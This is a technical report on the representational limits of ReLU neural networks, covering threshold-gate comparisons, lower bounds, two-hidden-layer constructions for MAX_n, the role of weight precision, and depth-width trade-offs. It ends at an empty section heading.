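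On real inputs, a layer of threshold gates can need exponentially more units than a layer of ReLU neurons. The test "max(0, x) + max(0, y) ≥ 1" uses two ReLU neurons. It fails when x < 1, y < 1 and x + y < 1, a region with three straight edges. The output of a layer of threshold gates can change only along the gates' lines, so the layer needs a gate for each edge. With n neurons and n real inputs, the region has a face for every non-empty subset of the inputs, or 2^n − 1 faces. Pan and Srikumar prove that matching some ReLU networks with n hidden neurons takes exactly this many threshold units, which is 1,023 for ten neurons and over a million for twenty.

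In this example, the gap disappears when every input is 0 or 1. Then max(0, x) is just x, and the test is whether at least one bit is 1, which one threshold gate can compute.

Pan and Srikumar also show that some networks with n threshold units have no equivalent ReLU network with one hidden layer and fewer than n neurons.

They also tested the comparison in training, using 10,000 random points labelled by a random network of 3 or 10 ReLU neurons. New ReLU networks of the same size as the labelling network always reached low error. Networks of near-threshold units, tanh(10,000z), failed at that size and often did poorly even with 2^n units, where a correct solution exists. The gradient of tanh(10,000z) is almost zero nearly everywhere, so the poor results with 2^n units probably reflect the difficulty of training such units.

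### Hard functions when the weights are small

Counting shows that most functions need exponential width, but it does not identify a specific one. Proving a lower bound for an explicit function, meaning one that a simple program computes, is harder, and the difficulty depends on the network's weights.

Suppose the first-layer weights are integers between −W and W, and the input consists of two n-bit strings x and y. The network's outputs form a table with a row for each x and a column for each y. Each neuron depends on x only through a weighted sum of x's bits, which takes at most nW + 1 values. The neuron's table therefore has at most nW + 1 different rows, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is also at most nW + 1. The table of a network with w neurons is a weighted sum of such tables plus a constant, so its rank is at most w(nW + 1) + 1.

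The sign-rank of a Boolean function is the smallest rank of any table whose entries all fall on the correct side of a cut-off. Forster proved in 2002 that inner product mod 2, the parity of the number of positions where two n-bit strings both have a 1, has sign-rank at least 2^(n/2). A network with one hidden layer and integer weights of size at most W therefore needs about 2^(n/2)/(nW) neurons, even if its output only has to fall on the correct side of the cut-off. For 100-bit strings and 8-bit weights, that is about 89 billion neurons. A network with two hidden layers can compute the function with 200 neurons, 100 for the ANDs and 100 for the parity.

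Mukherjee and Basu extend the sign-rank method to deeper networks. They restrict only the bottom layer, whose weights must be bounded integers and whose neurons must all rank the possible inputs in the same order. Without this common ordering, combining neurons in later layers could multiply the number of different rows. They call these restrictions "somewhat unconventional". The restrictions matter because their hard function, due to Chattopadhyay and Mande, has a linear-size threshold circuit when the weights are unrestricted. For one hidden layer and 2m input bits, their bound is about 2^(m^(1/8))/(mW). Ignoring constants, this exceeds 1 only when m is above roughly 10^13, so the bound describes asymptotic growth and is trivial at practical sizes.

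### Hard functions when the weights are free

With arbitrary weights, the bounds for explicit functions are far weaker. Mukherjee and Basu's second result concerns the Andreev function, which a short program can compute. The function uses half of its n bits as a lookup table and the other half to encode an address in that table. For n = 2,048, the table has 1,024 entries. The other half supplies ten rows of 102 bits, the parities of the rows form a ten-bit address, and the output is the table entry at that address.

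The proof fixes most of the input at random, leaving one bit free in each row. What remains of the Andreev function is a function of about log n bits whose truth table is the lookup table, so it can be any function of those bits. Fixing the input also shrinks the network, because the sum in a ReLU neuron usually then has the same sign for every setting of the free bits. If the sum is always negative, the neuron always outputs 0. If it is always positive, the neuron is linear and can be replaced by direct wires to the output. On average, only a fraction of about log n/√n of the neurons remain. If the original network was small, there are too few possible remaining networks to match most lookup tables. One hidden layer of ReLU neurons with a cut-off therefore needs at least on the order of n^(1−δ) neurons, for every δ > 0, to agree with the Andreev function on even 51% of inputs.

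This bound is almost linear, though the function's best one-layer network may well be exponentially large. Kane and Williams proved a bound of about n^1.5 for threshold gates in 2016, and Mukherjee and Basu adapt their proof. The ReLU bound seems to be weaker because it relies on Maass's count of small networks, whose exponent grows with the square of the number of weights. Bounds that Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2017 for piecewise-linear networks imply a count whose exponent is nearly linear in the number of weights. With that count, the same proof would give about n^1.5 for ReLU neurons too.

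*Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions* (Williams, 2018) proves lower bounds beyond every fixed polynomial width, but not for explicit functions. For every k, some function in NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates checkable in polynomial time, has no exact one-hidden-layer ReLU network with n^k neurons, whatever the weights. To rule out all polynomial widths with a single function, the theorem has to allow checking time n^α(n), where α(n) can grow arbitrarily slowly. For example, α(n) can be the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to get down to 1, which is at most 5 for every n up to 2^65536.

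Suppose, for contradiction, that networks of n^k neurons could compute everything in NP. One such network would then take a circuit, an input and a gate number, and return that gate's value. To confirm that a circuit outputs 0 on all 2^n inputs, a verifier could guess this network and check it. Let f be the network's output. The sum of f²(1 − f)² over all inputs is zero exactly when f is always 0 or 1, and similar sums test whether each gate's value is right. Williams expands these sums into sums of products of at most four ReLU neurons and computes each in about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n. By an earlier theorem of Murray and Williams, verification this fast implies that NP contains functions without small circuits. But small ReLU networks can be converted into small circuits, which contradicts the assumption.

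The argument shows that at least one function in NP is hard, but it doesn't identify which. It also applies only to networks whose output is exactly 0 or 1, so a network whose output only has to fall on the correct side of a cut-off could still be small.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Sums of ReLU neurons, sums of threshold gates and sums of exact threshold gates (which output 1 when a weighted sum equals a set number) can replace one another on binary inputs with only a polynomial increase in size. An explicit function that no one-hidden-layer ReLU network of polynomial width can represent would therefore also give a super-polynomial lower bound for sums of exact threshold gates. Proving such a bound has been a major open problem for decades, according to *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025). That paper relates the problem to the Walsh–Hadamard matrix,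 a table of parities. A strong enough lower bound on two-layer linear circuits for this matrix would give a subexponential lower bound for sums of exact threshold gates.

The 2025 paper also derives a lower bound for the matrix from either the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis or the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. The first is false because it implies the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has been disproved. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the weaker hypothesis, and Anthropic's Claude gave an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, the standard hard logic problem, in subexponential time. The disproof does not by itself settle the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture.

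Faster algorithms also yield lower bounds through Williams's method. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) applies this method to circuits.

For functions computable in polynomial time, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* extends Kane and Williams's n^1.5 lower bound to sigmoid networks with two hidden layers and polynomially bounded weights. Sigmoid neurons are harder to handle than ReLU neurons in this kind of proof because fixing most of the input does not make them constant or linear, so the proof has to approximate them by low-degree polynomials. The paper also cites a lower bound of order n/log n neurons for ReLU networks of any depth that compute inner product mod 2. With unrestricted weights, all of these bounds are far below the exponential width that a counting argument shows most functions need.

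## Why two hidden layers are enough when width is unlimited

One neuron computes the OR of n bits, however many bits there are. On bits, OR is the same function as MAX_n, the largest of n numbers. On real inputs the one-neuron formula breaks down (for 2 and 3 it gives 1 instead of 3). Two real numbers still need only one hidden layer, because

max(x1, x2) = max(0, x1) − max(0, −x1) + max(0, x2 − x1),

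where the first two terms add up to x1. Three numbers need two hidden layers. With two real inputs, each neuron in a first hidden layer bends the output along a complete straight line, equally sharply at every point of the line. The function max(0, x, y) bends along three half-lines that end at the origin, and no combination of complete lines produces a half-line. Until October 2026 nobody knew whether larger n needs more than two layers.

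### Why MAX_n decides the depth of every function

Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every CPWL function of d variables is a sum, with plus and minus signs, of maxima of d + 1 affine functions. An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The six-neuron network at the start of this report, for example, computes

min(y, max(0, x)) = y + max(0, x) − max(0, x, y).

The first two terms also count as maxima of three affine functions, with repeated entries.

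If a network with k hidden layers computes MAX_(d+1), then k hidden layers are enough to compute any CPWL function of d variables, because copies of the network can compute the terms side by side and the output layer can add them. Networks with fewer hidden layers than MAX_(d+1) requires cannot compute all of these functions, because max(0, x1, …, xd) is one of them, and any network for it yields a network for MAX_(d+1) with the same number of hidden layers. The hardest CPWL function of d variables therefore needs exactly as many hidden layers as MAX_(d+1).

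### From the tournament to the theorem

The obvious way to find the largest of n numbers is a tournament. Each hidden layer compares the remaining numbers in pairs and passes on the larger of each pair, so n numbers take log2(n) hidden layers, rounded up. In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that this is optimal, and partial results supported this. For example, Grillo, Hertrich and Loho proved in *Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement* (2025) that the depth must grow at least like log log n for a restricted class of networks, roughly those that bend only where two inputs are equal. But nobody had proved that any function needs more than two hidden layers when the weights are unrestricted.

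In 2025 Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved the conjecture by computing MAX_5 with two hidden layers instead of the three a tournament takes. Using that network as a building block, they computed the maximum of n numbers with ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers.

In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* gave a two-hidden-layer representation of MAX_12, found by computer search. The search covered only networks whose first layer computes maxima of pairs and whose second-layer units each take the larger of two sums of those maxima. MAX_n does not depend on the order of its inputs, so the search could average each candidate over all orders and then check it only on inputs sorted from smallest to largest, where MAX_n is the last number. The output weights are then the solution to a finite system of linear equations, which a computer can solve in exact fractions.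 Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, reached MAX_8 with a separate search.

The largest n that each construction handles at a given depth is:

| hidden layers | tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | computer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

The July paper conjectured that two hidden layers always suffice, though a proof seemed out of reach with the techniques of the time. Three proofs appeared about three months later. Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers suffice for MAX_n at every n, and so for every function that a ReLU network can compute. They list two concurrent works with similar constructions but different analysis, one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar and the other by Zimmermann (2026). In *Two hidden layer suffice*, Zimmermann names an unpublished draft by three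 of Brunck's group as inspiration.

### Networks as polytopes

The proofs translate networks into geometry. A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, such as a polygon in the plane or a polyhedron in space. Its support function takes a vector x and returns the largest value of p1x1 + … + pnxn over all points p of the polytope. The largest value occurs at a corner, so the support function is a maximum of linear functions, one per corner. MAX_n is the support function of the simplex whose corners are the unit points (1, 0, …, 0) to (0, …, 0, 1). The simplex is a segment for n = 2, a triangle for n = 3 and a tetrahedron for n = 4.

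Each operation in a network without biases has a geometric counterpart:

| operation on functions | operation on polytopes |
|---|---|
| add a linear function | shift the polytope |
| apply one neuron to a linear function a·x | take the segment from 0 to a |
| add two functions | add every point of one polytope to every point of the other |
| take the larger of two functions | take the convex hull of both polytopes |

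Subtraction has no matching operation on polytopes, because the difference of two support functions is usually not a support function. The proofs therefore use signed sums of polytopes.

Adding segments with independent directions gives a parallelogram, or in higher dimensions a parallelepiped. Take one that starts at a point b and has edges t1, …, tk, and join it to the origin to form a pyramid. The support function of the pyramid is

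max(0, b·x + max(0, t1·x) + … + max(0, tk·x)).

Each inner maximum is a first-layer neuron, and the outer maximum is a single second-layer neuron. Two more first-layer neurons can supply b·x. If the apex lies elsewhere, the formula changes only by a linear function. Brunck and colleagues call these pyramids "paramids". MAX_n needs only two hidden layers if the simplex can be written as a signed sum of paramids.

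The main tool is a rule for cutting. If a flat cut divides a polytope P into P′ and P″, which then share a face F, the support functions satisfy

h(P) = h(P′) + h(P″) − h(F).

The rule already gives a formula for MAX_4. The tetrahedron for MAX_4 and a suitable pyramid over a parallelogram fit together into a prism, and the prism is the sum of a triangle and a segment. Solving the rule for the tetrahedron gives

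max(x1, x2, x3, x4) = max(x1, x2, x3) + max(0, x4 − x3) + max(x1, x2, x4) − max(x4, max(x1, x2) + max(0, x4 − x3)).

For the inputs 0, 1, 2, 5 the right side is 2 + 3 + 5 − 5 = 5. Every term on the right needs at most two hidden layers. A tournament also computes the maximum of four numbers in two hidden layers, so this formula saves no depth. But it writes a maximum in terms of pyramids and maxima of fewer numbers, and the general proof does the same for every n.

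### The combinatorial proof

Brunck and colleagues give two proofs. The combinatorial one shows that, apart from terms that involve maxima of at most n − 1 numbers,

MAX_n = ((−1)^n / n!) × Σ (−1)^|M| h(K).

The sum has one pyramid K for each choice of a coordinate v, an order π of the other n − 1 coordinates, and a set M of positions from 2 to n − 1 in π. By induction, the leftover maxima can also be computed by networks with two hidden layers, and the output layer adds everything up.

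The proof enlarges the simplex by a factor of n and moves its centre to the origin, so that it consists of all points y whose coordinates add up to 0 and are all at least −1. The proof then cuts this enlarged simplex into regions according to which coordinates are positive. For n = 3 the simplex is a triangle. Three lines through its centre, parallel to the sides, cut it into three small triangles, where two coordinates are positive, and three rhombi, where one is.

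Each region is a sum of smaller simplices, one for each negative coordinate. If a region has two or more negative coordinates, each of these simplices has at most n − 1 corners, so the region contributes only maxima of at most n − 1 numbers. The n regions with a single negative coordinate are shifted copies of the original simplex. In the picture, each rhombus is a sum of two segments, so it contributes only maxima of two numbers, and the three small triangles are copies of the original triangle.

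Next, the proof covers the same regions with pyramids. Each pyramid has its apex at the centre and its base on a boundary plane y_v = −1 of the enlarged simplex. For n = 3 there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 pyramids, which are triangles because their bases are segments. Six have a plus sign, and each is half of a rhombus cut along its long diagonal. The other six have a minus sign and are the three small triangles, each counted twice. The signs therefore add up to +1 at every point of a rhombus and −2 at every point of a small triangle.

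For general n, the proof must show that the signed count is the same at every point of a region. If s coordinates of the point are positive, the count is (−1)^(s+1) × s! × (n − 1 − s)!. Take a point y, let v be the index of its lowest coordinate, and let t = −y_v. Pyramids for other choices of v cancel out. The remaining coordinates add up to t, so adding them one at a time in the order π gives a walk from 0 to t. After summing over all sets M, an order contributes +1 or −1 if the walk steps up whenever it is below t and down whenever it is above t, and otherwise it contributes 0. Brunck and colleagues compare this to a thermostat.

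For example, the point (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, −0.6) has t = 0.6. The order 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 gives the levels 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and satisfies the thermostat rule, as does the order 0.3, 0.5, −0.2. The order 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 breaks the rule because the walk steps down from 0.5, which is below 0.6. The other three orders also fail. Each valid order contributes −1, so the count is −2, which agrees with the formula for s = 2 and n = 4. In general, for each ordering of the positive coordinates and each ordering of the negative ones, exactly one way of interleaving them satisfies the rule, so there are s! × (n − 1 − s)! valid orders.

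An extension of the cutting rule carries these counts over to support functions. If two signed collections of polytopes cover every point equally often, their support functions have equal signed sums. If the coverage differs only on boundaries, the sums differ only by lower-dimensional terms. The signed sum of the pyramids' support functions therefore equals the weighted sum for the regions. Only the n copies of the simplex matter. Each has weight (−1)^n × (n − 1)!, so together they contribute (−1)^n × n! times MAX_n. Dividing by (−1)^n × n! gives the formula. For the triangle, the total weight is 3 × (−2) = −6.

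For n = 3 the result is trivial, because a triangle is already a pyramid over a segment. The formula is first needed at n = 4, where the simplex is a tetrahedron, which is not one of the pyramids.

The other proof uses homological algebra, which studies shapes through their boundaries. If one ignores lower-dimensional pieces, the boundary of a polytope determines the polytope. The faces of a simplex are smaller simplices, which by induction are signed sums of paramids, and the proof fills in this boundary with higher-dimensional paramids. This shows that a network with two hidden layers exists but doesn't write one out. According to Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, Tallavarjula and Rastegar write one out and verify it with Laplace transforms, which turn the identity into one between rational functions.

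### What the AI models contributed

Brunck and colleagues report using two ChatGPT models for the homological proof. They devised the overall strategy and the main constructions themselves. The models' largest contributions were a proof of the condition under which a closed arrangement of parallelepipeds can be filled in, and a doubling trick that makes any arrangement meet that condition.

For the combinatorial proof, the researchers proposed cutting the simplex into pyramids and handling lower dimensions by induction, and they suggested combining this with ideas from the MAX_12 search. Claude Opus 5.5 then calculated small cases, found patterns in the solutions and proposed the concrete constructions behind the covering count. The model therefore supplied a good part of the central argument, working within the researchers' plan.

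Claude Code also translated the combinatorial proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, "with minimal human intervention". The authors checked that the Lean definitions and statements mean what they should. Zimmermann wrote a separate Lean proof with help from Claude and Codex. Both formal proofs cover MAX_n, and the extension to all CPWL functions relies on Wang and Sun's 2005 theorem.

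### The price of two layers

The formula of Brunck and colleagues has n choices of v, (n − 1)! orders and 2^(n−2) sets M, which gives n! × 2^(n−2) pyramids as written. Some of them coincide, like the small triangles in the picture, and a network can merge these. The count omits the lower-dimensional terms, which the paper doesn't list.

For ten inputs, the sizes compare as follows:

| network for MAX_10 | hidden layers | size |
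|---|---|---|
| tournament | 4 | 31 neurons |
| Brunck and colleagues | 2 | 929 million pyramids, before merging and without lower-dimensional terms |
| Tallavarjula and Rastegar | 2 | 10.1 billion second-layer neurons before merging |
| Zimmermann | 2 | 56 first-layer neurons and at most about 1.25 trillion in the second layer |

The three two-layer figures are measured differently, so ranking them means little. All three are upper bounds or raw counts, and the smallest two-layer network could be far smaller. For six inputs, the formula as written has 11,520 pyramids, but Myrisiotis found a two-layer network with 17 neurons in one layer and 41 in the other. A tournament on six inputs uses 17 neurons in total, in three layers.

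The growth is the larger concern. Myrisiotis points out that none of the three known constructions has been proved to have polynomial total encoding length, meaning that the number of bits needed to write down all the weights grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The formula of Brunck and colleagues and the unmerged network of Tallavarjula and Rastegar both grow like 2 to the power of a constant times n log n. Nobody has shown that such growth is necessary. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that the width must grow faster than n at any fixed depth, but no lower bound that grows with n is known for the width of the second layer alone. Myrisiotis also constructs networks of polynomial total length whose depth grows like log n / log log n, slightly more slowly than the depth of a tournament.

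For functions of a few variables, the network size is manageable because the number of neurons needed to compute MAX_(d+1) is constant when d is fixed. A CPWL function of three variables needs one MAX_4 per term, however many terms it has.

### Weight precision changes the answer

The two-layer networks have rational weights, and some of these weights must be fractions. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved in 2023 that a network with integer weights needs log2(n) hidden layers, rounded up, to compute MAX_n. The 2021 conjecture therefore holds for networks with integer weights.

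The reason is a parity argument, which is easiest to see in the plane. Measure area in units of the smallest triangle with integer corners, which is half of a unit square. With integer weights, one hidden layer produces sums of segments with integer endpoints. Such a sum splits into parallelograms, each made of two equal triangles, so its area is even. The triangle for max(0, x, y) has area 1. Subtracting polygons doesn't help, because the area of a sum of two integer polygons differs from the sum of their areas by an even number. The same argument works in higher dimensions. With k hidden layers, the polytopes have even volume in dimension 2^k, in units of the smallest simplex, while the simplex for MAX_n with n = 2^k + 1 has volume 1. A network with k hidden layers therefore cannot compute MAX_n beyond n = 2^k, which a tournament achieves.

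*On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (Averkov, Hojny and Merkert, 2025) extends the argument to weights that have a finite expansion in some base N, such as binary fractions (N = 2) or decimals (N = 10). If a prime p does not divide N, computing MAX_n takes at least log_p(n) hidden layers, rounded up. The proof replaces "even" with "divisible by p" and works in dimension p^k. Multiplying the network by a common denominator makes its weights integers, but also enlarges the simplex, whose volume becomes a power of that denominator. If p doesn't divide the denominator, it doesn't divide the volume either, and the contradiction remains. The biases can be any real numbers.

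For the largest of 1,000 numbers this gives:

| weights allowed | smallest missing prime | hidden layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| integers | 2 | exactly 10 |
| binary fractions or decimals | 3 | 7 or 8 |
| denominators with factors 2 and 3 only | 5 | at least 5 |
| denominators with factors 2, 3 and 5 only | 7 | at least 4 |
| all rational numbers | none | exactly 2 |

The upper figure of 8 comes from the construction of Bakaev and colleagues, whose denominators are powers of two.

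The same bound implies that every prime p with p² < n must divide the common denominator of a two-layer network's weights. For n = 1,000 these are the eleven primes from 2 to 31, whose product is 200,560,490,130, so the common denominator is at least that large. Myrisiotis turns the lower bound into an algorithm that, for a fixed prime and depth, takes a network that is too shallow and finds an input on which it fails.

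### What this means for real hardware

Floating-point numbers are binary fractions, so with exact arithmetic, no network with six or fewer hidden layers and floating-point weights can equal MAX_1000 on all real inputs. This includes every network obtained by rounding the weights of an exact network with two hidden layers.

The depth bounds apply only to networks that compute MAX_n exactly on all real inputs, and they set no minimum error for networks that approximate it. The universality results imply that a single wide hidden layer can approximate MAX_n on a bounded range, or match it on the finitely many inputs a computer can represent if the weights are precise enough.

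The fractions can also be moved out of the network. According to Myrisiotis, the network of Tallavarjula and Rastegar has integer weights in its hidden layers, and the denominators of its output weights divide (n − 1)!. Multiplying the output weights by (n − 1)! therefore gives an integer network with two hidden layers that computes (n − 1)! × MAX_n exactly, and one division then gives the maximum. The factor is only 362,880 for ten inputs, but for 1,000 inputs it has 2,565 digits, too many for any standard number format to store exactly.

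Real hardware also rounds every sum, so even networks with small integer weights are not exact when they run on it. The formula for max(x1, x2) at the start of this section uses only the weights 1 and −1. With x1 = −100,000,000 and x2 = 0.1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the difference x2 − x1 is 100,000,000.1, which rounds to 100,000,000. The network then subtracts 100,000,000 and returns 0 instead of 0.1. A proof that a network of any depth computes MAX_n on the real numbers therefore doesn't automatically apply to the program that runs the network.

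## How much width extra depth saves

Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers can compute every CPWL function, but the known two-layer networks for MAX_n are far wider than the deeper tournament network, so extra layers can save width. The saving depends on the function, whether its inputs are real numbers or bits, and whether the network must be exact.

### Composing layers multiplies the pieces

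The tent function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two neurons compute it on that interval:

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2).

Applying t to its own output produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, t(x) falls back to 0, and t(t(x)) traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so k applications give 2^(k−1) tents, made of 2^k straight pieces. The network that computes this has k hidden layers of two neurons each.

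Widening a layer adds pieces much more slowly. Suppose the numbers entering a layer are all linear in x on each of P intervals. Within one interval, a neuron's weighted sum is a straight line and crosses zero at most once, so w neurons cut the interval into at most w + 1 parts. A network with one real input, h hidden layers and width w therefore has at most (w + 1)^h pieces. The width is in the base and the depth is in the exponent. For 20 applications of the tent, which make 1,048,576 pieces, this gives:

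| hidden layers | width needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1,048,575 |
| 2 | at least 1,023 |
| 4 | at least 31 |
| 10 | at least 3 |
| 20 | 2 is enough |

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used this idea to prove a theorem about approximation. For every k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes exactly, but every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons differs from it by at least 1/64 on average over the unit cube. (Telgarsky also puts a ReLU on the output and counts it as a layer.) The function is the tent applied k³ + 4 times to the first input, and it crosses the height 1/2 far more often than the shallow network can. Between consecutive crossings of the shallow network, the network stays on one side of 1/2 while the function keeps switching sides, so the network is on the wrong side for about half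 the inputs.

As stated, the theorem shows a saving in total neurons only when k is at least 13. At k = 13, the deep network has 6,603 neurons and the shallow one needs more than 8,192. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) raises the bound for ReLU networks from order 2^k to order 2^(k²), so the saving is large at much smaller k. Telgarsky's version is weaker but also covers other activation functions and sums of decision trees.

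The theorem compares networks of k layers with networks of about k³ layers, so it does not show that a single extra layer helps. Eldan and Shamir proved at almost the same time that one extra layer can help. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes their functions, which a network with two hidden layers can compute with width polynomial in the number of inputs, but which a network with one hidden layer needs exponential width to approximate.

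The main weakness of the tent example is that few practical tasks need such a steep function. After 20 applications, moving x by less than a millionth can change the output from 0 to 1.

The example also doesn't show that depth saves width when the inputs are bits. At x = 0 and x = 1, the repeated tent is always 0. If n input bits instead spell out x as a binary fraction, then apart from ties at 1/2, the tent applied k times is above 1/2 exactly when bits k and k + 1 differ. Two neurons can check whether those bits differ. For example, x = 0.3 is 0.01001… in binary, and the successive values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. Bits 1 and 2 differ, bits 2 and 3 differ, and bits 3 and 4 are equal.

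### The largest of d numbers

MAX_d is a much tamer function. Its slope never exceeds 1, and along any straight line it has at most d pieces, so counting pieces gives no useful bound. Safran nevertheless proved that a network with h hidden layers that computes MAX_d exactly on inputs between 0 and 1 has width at least

0.1 × d^(1 + 1/(2^(h−1) − 1)).

The theorem applies only when d is large compared with the depth:

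| hidden layers | width grows at least like | smallest d covered | bound at that d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d² | 256 | about 6,600 |
| 3 | d^(4/3) | 65,536 | about 264,000 |
| 4 | d^(8/7) | about 4.3 billion | about 10.2 billion |

For 65,536 inputs, a tournament with three neurons per pair has width 98,304 and 16 hidden layers. A network with only three hidden layers needs at least 2.7 times that width. Adding layers cannot reduce the width much below the tournament's, because Safran, Reichman and Valiant showed in earlier work that MAX_d needs width at least d at every depth.

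The proof is easiest to follow with two hidden layers and 100 inputs. Safran first converts the network into one that has no biases, is correct on all real inputs, and has first-layer neurons that each read at least two inputs. This at most doubles the width. Safran then draws a graph with one point per input and a line between every two points, 4,950 lines in all. For each first-layer neuron, Safran erases the line between the two lowest-numbered inputs it reads.

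Turán's theorem limits how many lines a graph can have without containing a clique of a given size, which is a set of points all joined to each other. A graph on 100 points without a triangle has at most 2,500 lines. If the converted first layer has fewer than 2,450 neurons, more than 2,500 lines remain, so three of the inputs still form a triangle.

Every first-layer neuron reads at least one input outside the triangle, since a neuron that read only triangle inputs would have erased one of the triangle's lines. Suppose the outside inputs are very large negative numbers, each far larger in size than the one before. The largest in size that a neuron reads then determines the sign of its sum, as long as the three triangle inputs stay between 0 and 1. Each neuron is therefore always on or always off, which makes the layer linear, so the next layer can absorb it. That leaves a network with one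 hidden layer that computes the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible. The converted network therefore has width at least 2,450, and the original at least 1,225.

Safran also fixes a gap in Mukherjee and Basu's proof of that impossibility. Their proof assumed that every neuron's bend appears in the output, but two neurons that bend along the same line can cancel each other's bends.

Repeating the same step removes hidden layers one at a time. If the first layer has width w, Turán's theorem leaves a clique of about d²/w inputs, ignoring constants. With three hidden layers, the network that remains has two, and it must find the largest of those d²/w numbers, so w is at least of order (d²/w)². That gives w³ ≥ d⁴, or w ≥ d^(4/3). With four hidden layers, the same argument has the power 4/3 in place of the square and gives w ≥ d^(8/7).

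The d² lower bound for two hidden layers is far below the size of the known constructions. At d = 10 it requires a width of only 9. Approximation needs much less width than those constructions. Safran, Reichman and Valiant approximate MAX_d arbitrarily closely, on average over the inputs, with two hidden layers of width about d², but the weights grow as the error shrinks.

### A separation on bit inputs

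Safran's bound also no longer holds on bits, where MAX_d is OR. The effect of depth on bits is well understood for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. For every depth, results of Sipser and Håstad from the 1980s give an explicit function that needs a far larger circuit with one layer fewer. For threshold and ReLU networks, comparable results with yes/no outputs separate only one hidden layer from two. Krishnan and Mossel separate all depths by allowing real-valued outputs.

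Their function starts from 1 and multiplies by the square root of the i-th prime whenever bit i is 1. For three bits the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and the input 101 gives √2 × √5 = √10. The eight possible outputs are

1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30.

These numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that a combination of them with rational coefficients equals zero only if every coefficient is zero. Besicovitch proved in 1940 that the same holds for any number of primes, so n bits give 2^n independent outputs.

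The deep network is the chain of switches from the section on logical rules. Layer i multiplies the running product by the square root of the i-th prime if bit i is 1, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. For n = 100, the largest prime is 541, and Krishnan and Mossel's choice of the switching constant M is 541^50, about 10^137.

Packing the bits into one binary fraction avoids copying every unused bit forward, which would make the network about n neurons wide. In each layer, two neurons form the switch, one carries the fraction, and two extract its leading bit for the next switch, so a strictly layered network of width five is enough. For 100 bits, it has 100 hidden layers and at most 500 neurons.

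### Counting paths

The lower bound comes from writing the output as a sum over paths. A path starts at an input bit or a bias and passes through one neuron per layer until it reaches the output. Its weight is the product of the weights along it. For a given input, a path contributes its weight if every neuron on it is on and it starts at a bias or at a bit equal to 1. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The path weights are the same for every input, so each output of the network is the sum of some of them.

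Sums drawn from a list of N numbers cannot include more than N linearly independent values. The product function has 2^n independent outputs, so the network needs at least 2^n paths. With h hidden layers of width w, the number of paths is

n·w^h + w^h + w^(h−1) + … + w + 1,

where the first term counts paths from input bits and the others count paths from biases. When w is at least n, this is at most a constant times w^(h+1). Krishnan and Mossel write d for the depth including the output layer, so d = h + 1, and state the result as w^d = Ω(2^n), which means that w^d is at least some constant times 2^n. The weights can be any real numbers, because the proof never looks at their values.

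Take n = 100 and d = 5, which is four hidden layers. The formula w^5 ≥ 2^100 gives a width of at least 2^20, or about one million, if the constant is ignored. Counting the paths exactly gives a stronger bound, because the first step of a path has only 101 possible starting points instead of w:

| hidden layers | width needed for 100 bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 2 | at least 1.1 × 10^14 |
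| 4 | at least 10.6 million |
| 8 | at least 3,254 |
| 20 | at least 26 |
| 100 | 5 is enough |

In general, a network of width polynomial in n needs at least on the order of n/log n layers, so the chain's depth is within a logarithmic factor of optimal.

This proof needs more than many different outputs. The function that reads n bits as a binary number also takes 2^n values, but they are all whole numbers, and therefore rational multiples of 1. A network with no hidden neurons computes this function.

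### Why the result needs exact real outputs

On bit inputs, a network with rational weights has only rational outputs, so it can never output √2. Since every floating-point number is rational, no network with floating-point weights, including the deep one, computes the product function exactly.

Rounding the outputs also removes the lower bound. Outputs rounded to N binary places are all multiples of 2^(−N), and for them the argument proves only that the network has at least one path.

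Shallow networks can in fact compute the rounded function. The class TC0 consists of the Boolean functions that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. Hesse, Allender and Barrington showed in 2002 that multiplying a long list of numbers is in TC0, and Krishnan and Mossel apply this to their own function. The logarithm of the product is

½(x1 ln 2 + x2 ln 3 + x3 ln 5 + …),

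which is a weighted sum of the bits. A circuit can compute this sum to high precision and then apply a truncated power series for the exponential. For the input 101, the sum is about 1.1513, and its exponential is 3.1623, which is √10 to four places. The first N bits of the output need only constant depth and a size polynomial in n and N. Replacing each threshold gate with two ReLU neurons gives a ReLU network with the same properties, so the advantage of depth exists only when the output must be correct to infinitely many digits.

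### Why a yes/no version would be hard to prove

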